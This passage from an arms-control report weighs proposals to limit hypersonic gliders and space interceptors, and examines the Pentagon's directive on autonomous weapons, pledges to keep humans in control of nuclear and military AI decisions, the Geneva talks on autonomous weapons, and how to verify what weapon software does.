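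Lee also doubts that a range limit is negotiable, because Russia and China built their weapons largely in response to American defences. The United States would now have reason to object too, since its own gliders are mostly regional. Lee sees more promise in a new treaty limiting defences against intercontinental missiles, combined with better defences at short and medium range. Those shorter-range defences would not weaken an adversary's ability to retaliate against the United States, because a Patriot battery protecting an air base cannot stop a warhead aimed at Chicago. Ratifying the treaty would take 67 votes in the US Senate.

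### What each proposal would reduce

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | How others could check | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hypersonic flight tests | Weapons reliable enough for a first strike | Satellites detect the boosters | Every country with a programme |
| Range limit on glide vehicles | Sudden regional attacks | Inspections and observed tests | China, Russia and the United States |
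| Limit on interceptors in space | Fear of losing a second strike | Radars and telescopes count satellites | The United States |
| Launch notifications | Mistaking a test or space launch for an attack | Compare notices with observed launches | Few |
| No missile with both nuclear and conventional versions | Warhead ambiguity | Inspectors with radiation detectors | China, and probably Russia |
| Shared early-warning data | False alarms | Compare with one's own sensors | Armed forces guarding secrets |

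A test ban would work by limiting a country's confidence in its weapons. If a weapon succeeds with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability pⁿ. A country that has seen n successes and no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that p is above 0.05^(1/n). That is 37 per cent after three tests, 74 per cent after ten and 90 per cent after thirty. A general who hopes to destroy a hundred silos at once needs to know that p is near the top of that range. A weapon that works half the time may be enough to retaliate against a city. A ban would therefore have the desirable effect of weakening first strikes more than second strikes.

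Cheating on a test ban would be hard to hide, since long flights need instrumented ranges and bright boosters. But countries could go on testing many of the same heat shields and steering methods in manoeuvring re-entry vehicles on ballistic missiles. Wartime firings also supply data, as Russia's use of the Tsirkon against Ukraine presumably has. The ban would have been far more valuable before 2019, when no country yet had a glider in service.

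Limiting interceptors in space would ease the fear that a missile shield could stop a weakened retaliatory strike. How much depends on the number of interceptors within reach of a launch. For China's northern silos, roughly one in 270 is in position at any moment, so a cap of 500 would leave the United States with about two, which China could accept. Against a fast-burning missile of the kind North Korea may build later, only about one in 1,400 is in position, so 500 satellites would have an interceptor within reach about a third of the time. A cap low enough to reassure China would therefore provide little protection against such missiles, and the United States would have to rely on interceptors on land and at sea.

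A ban on firing interceptors from orbit would be easier to verify than a cap on their number. Other countries can count satellites, but an interceptor may look much like any satellite with a large fuel tank, while tests are easier to recognise. A ban would also be easier to agree before Golden Dome's flight tests begin in 2027 than after the weapon has worked. However, only the United States has an orbital interceptor programme on this scale, so it would want something in return, most obviously a limit on Chinese warheads.

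Launch notifications require less of states and are less contentious. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. The obvious extension is to include China and cover shorter-range gliders. The 1995 Norwegian rocket incident showed that a notice is useless if it does not reach the radar crew, so an automated defence should receive notices directly. It should treat them as evidence rather than proof, because an attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

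Separating nuclear from conventional missiles would do more in a war, when nobody announces launches. Lee proposes that countries give up models that can carry either warhead and let others verify that they have done so. New START is a precedent, since its inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object on a missile was not nuclear. The Heller paper adds a legal reason to separate the two. The United States, Britain and Australia hold that a state may strike when it is about to lose its last clear chance to stop an attack. If a launcher might be nuclear and its missile could not be intercepted, more governments may adopt this view and attack before launch. China is the hardest to persuade, because mixing its nuclear and conventional forces may deter attacks on all of them.

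The United States and Russia have tried sharing warning data once. Over the new year of 2000, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado in case the date change caused computer errors. The two governments then agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did. An independent second source is the best protection against a false alarm, and the other side's satellites are the most independent source available. Missile defence has made sharing harder because, when the same satellites direct interceptors, their data also show a rival what the defence system can follow and where it loses track.

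### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

No treaty limits how far a country may automate its interceptors. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. That version was still current in late February 2026, when OpenAI published contract terms with the Pentagon that cited it. The directive is a policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

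The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgement can consist of deciding when to switch a system on, where, and against which kinds of target. A person does not have to approve each shot, although many people read the requirement that way. The system must also finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop and request further input from an operator.

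The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which could include a hypersonic barrage. The exemption covers only local defence of staffed installations or crewed platforms, and only against objects such as missiles, not people. An operator must be able to step in and stop the system.

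The exemption covers a Patriot battery at an air base and Aegis on a destroyer. A shield over a whole country is not local defence, and its satellites are not crewed platforms. The 2023 revision added an exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which might let a satellite defend itself but is unlikely to cover its defence of Washington. Golden Dome's orbital layer would therefore need the full review if it fired without approval for each shot. It is debatable whether the exemption covers some ground-based sites.

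The directive requires a review but leaves the Pentagon free to build what Emil Michael described. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve development, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is useful because a senior official has to sign off on the testing and the limits, though the public does not normally see the result of the review.

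### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further in promising human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time their countries had said so jointly. Russia, which built the only known system for partly automating retaliation, did not join the statement.

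The 2024 joint statement is one sentence long and provides no way to check compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American promise also covers the information behind that decision. A leader who personally ordered a launch because software had mistaken sunlight for missiles would still comply with the wording of the joint statement.

Donald Trump and Xi appear to have agreed something wider in Shenzhen in November 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out an interceptor that fires by itself,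 and perhaps a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The second would probably allow both, since nobody would call one interception a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has passed several non-binding resolutions on these subjects. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for one on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. The United States joined the opponents the following year. In November 2025, despite American and Russian objections, the assembly's disarmament committee also backed a resolution calling for human control over nuclear weapons that use AI in their command systems.

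Formal talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An expert group will draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, after which governments will decide whether to make it binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war are enough.

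The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Swiss chairman called the outcome of the talks a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments have agreed to write a text after more than ten years of discussion, but any one of them can still block it.

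Most of these governments are not worried about missile defence. Stop Killer Robots objected that the new mandate delays a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed limiting the targets, area and duration of other autonomous weapons, and requiring that people be able to intervene in time. A battery that fires only at fast objects near a base could meet those conditions, but an orbital layer covering several countries at all hours would have trouble meeting them.

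### Checking what software will do

Limits on automation are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which other countries can photograph and count. A Patriot crew that approves each shot in the morning can set the battery to fire by itself in the afternoon, and no satellite could detect the change. Software is also easy to copy or replace, so an inspector who approved one version could not be sure that it would still be running the next day.

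Showing inspectors the code would not solve this. It would help a rival design decoys, and nobody can predict from a learned model's millions of numbers how it will respond to an unfamiliar target. As a partial remedy, a country could give others a hash, a short string that is calculated from a program and changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could later use the hash to confirm that a particular computer held the same version, but they would still not know what the program did or whether another computer was connected to the launchers.

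Test records are more informative, but many tests are needed to show that errors are rare. If a system judges n harmless launches without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it would wrongly attack fewer than one peaceful launch in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 launches without a mistake. The world made just over 250 orbital launches in 2024. At that rate, a system that watched every launch with its weapons disconnected would need about 12 years. Developers can simulate the remaining launches, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

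The system can also log how long each operator had to veto a shot and what was on the screen, and examiners can insert false tracks during exercises without telling the crew. If a crew vetoes only two of twenty shots at false tracks, its supervision is a formality, whatever the manual requires. A country is unlikely to let a foreign government run these tests, but the Pentagon's testing office could run them, and Congress could refuse to fund a system that failed.

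Outsiders can more easily judge limits on where a weapon can fire, and at what, when the hardware imposes them. A Patriot battery cannot reach a rocket climbing from a launch site many hundreds of kilometres away, however its software is programmed. An orbital interceptor that can reach a North Korean missile can reach a Chinese one a few minutes later, so only software would enforce a promise to fire only at North Korea. Rivals would have to judge that promise by the system's behaviour, such as years of announced space launches passing without incident.

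A hotline can work without verification. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Such channels help only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call would also come too late to stop a mistaken interception, which is over in a minute or two, but it could reach the other government before it decided how to respond, provided that a person still had to make that decision.
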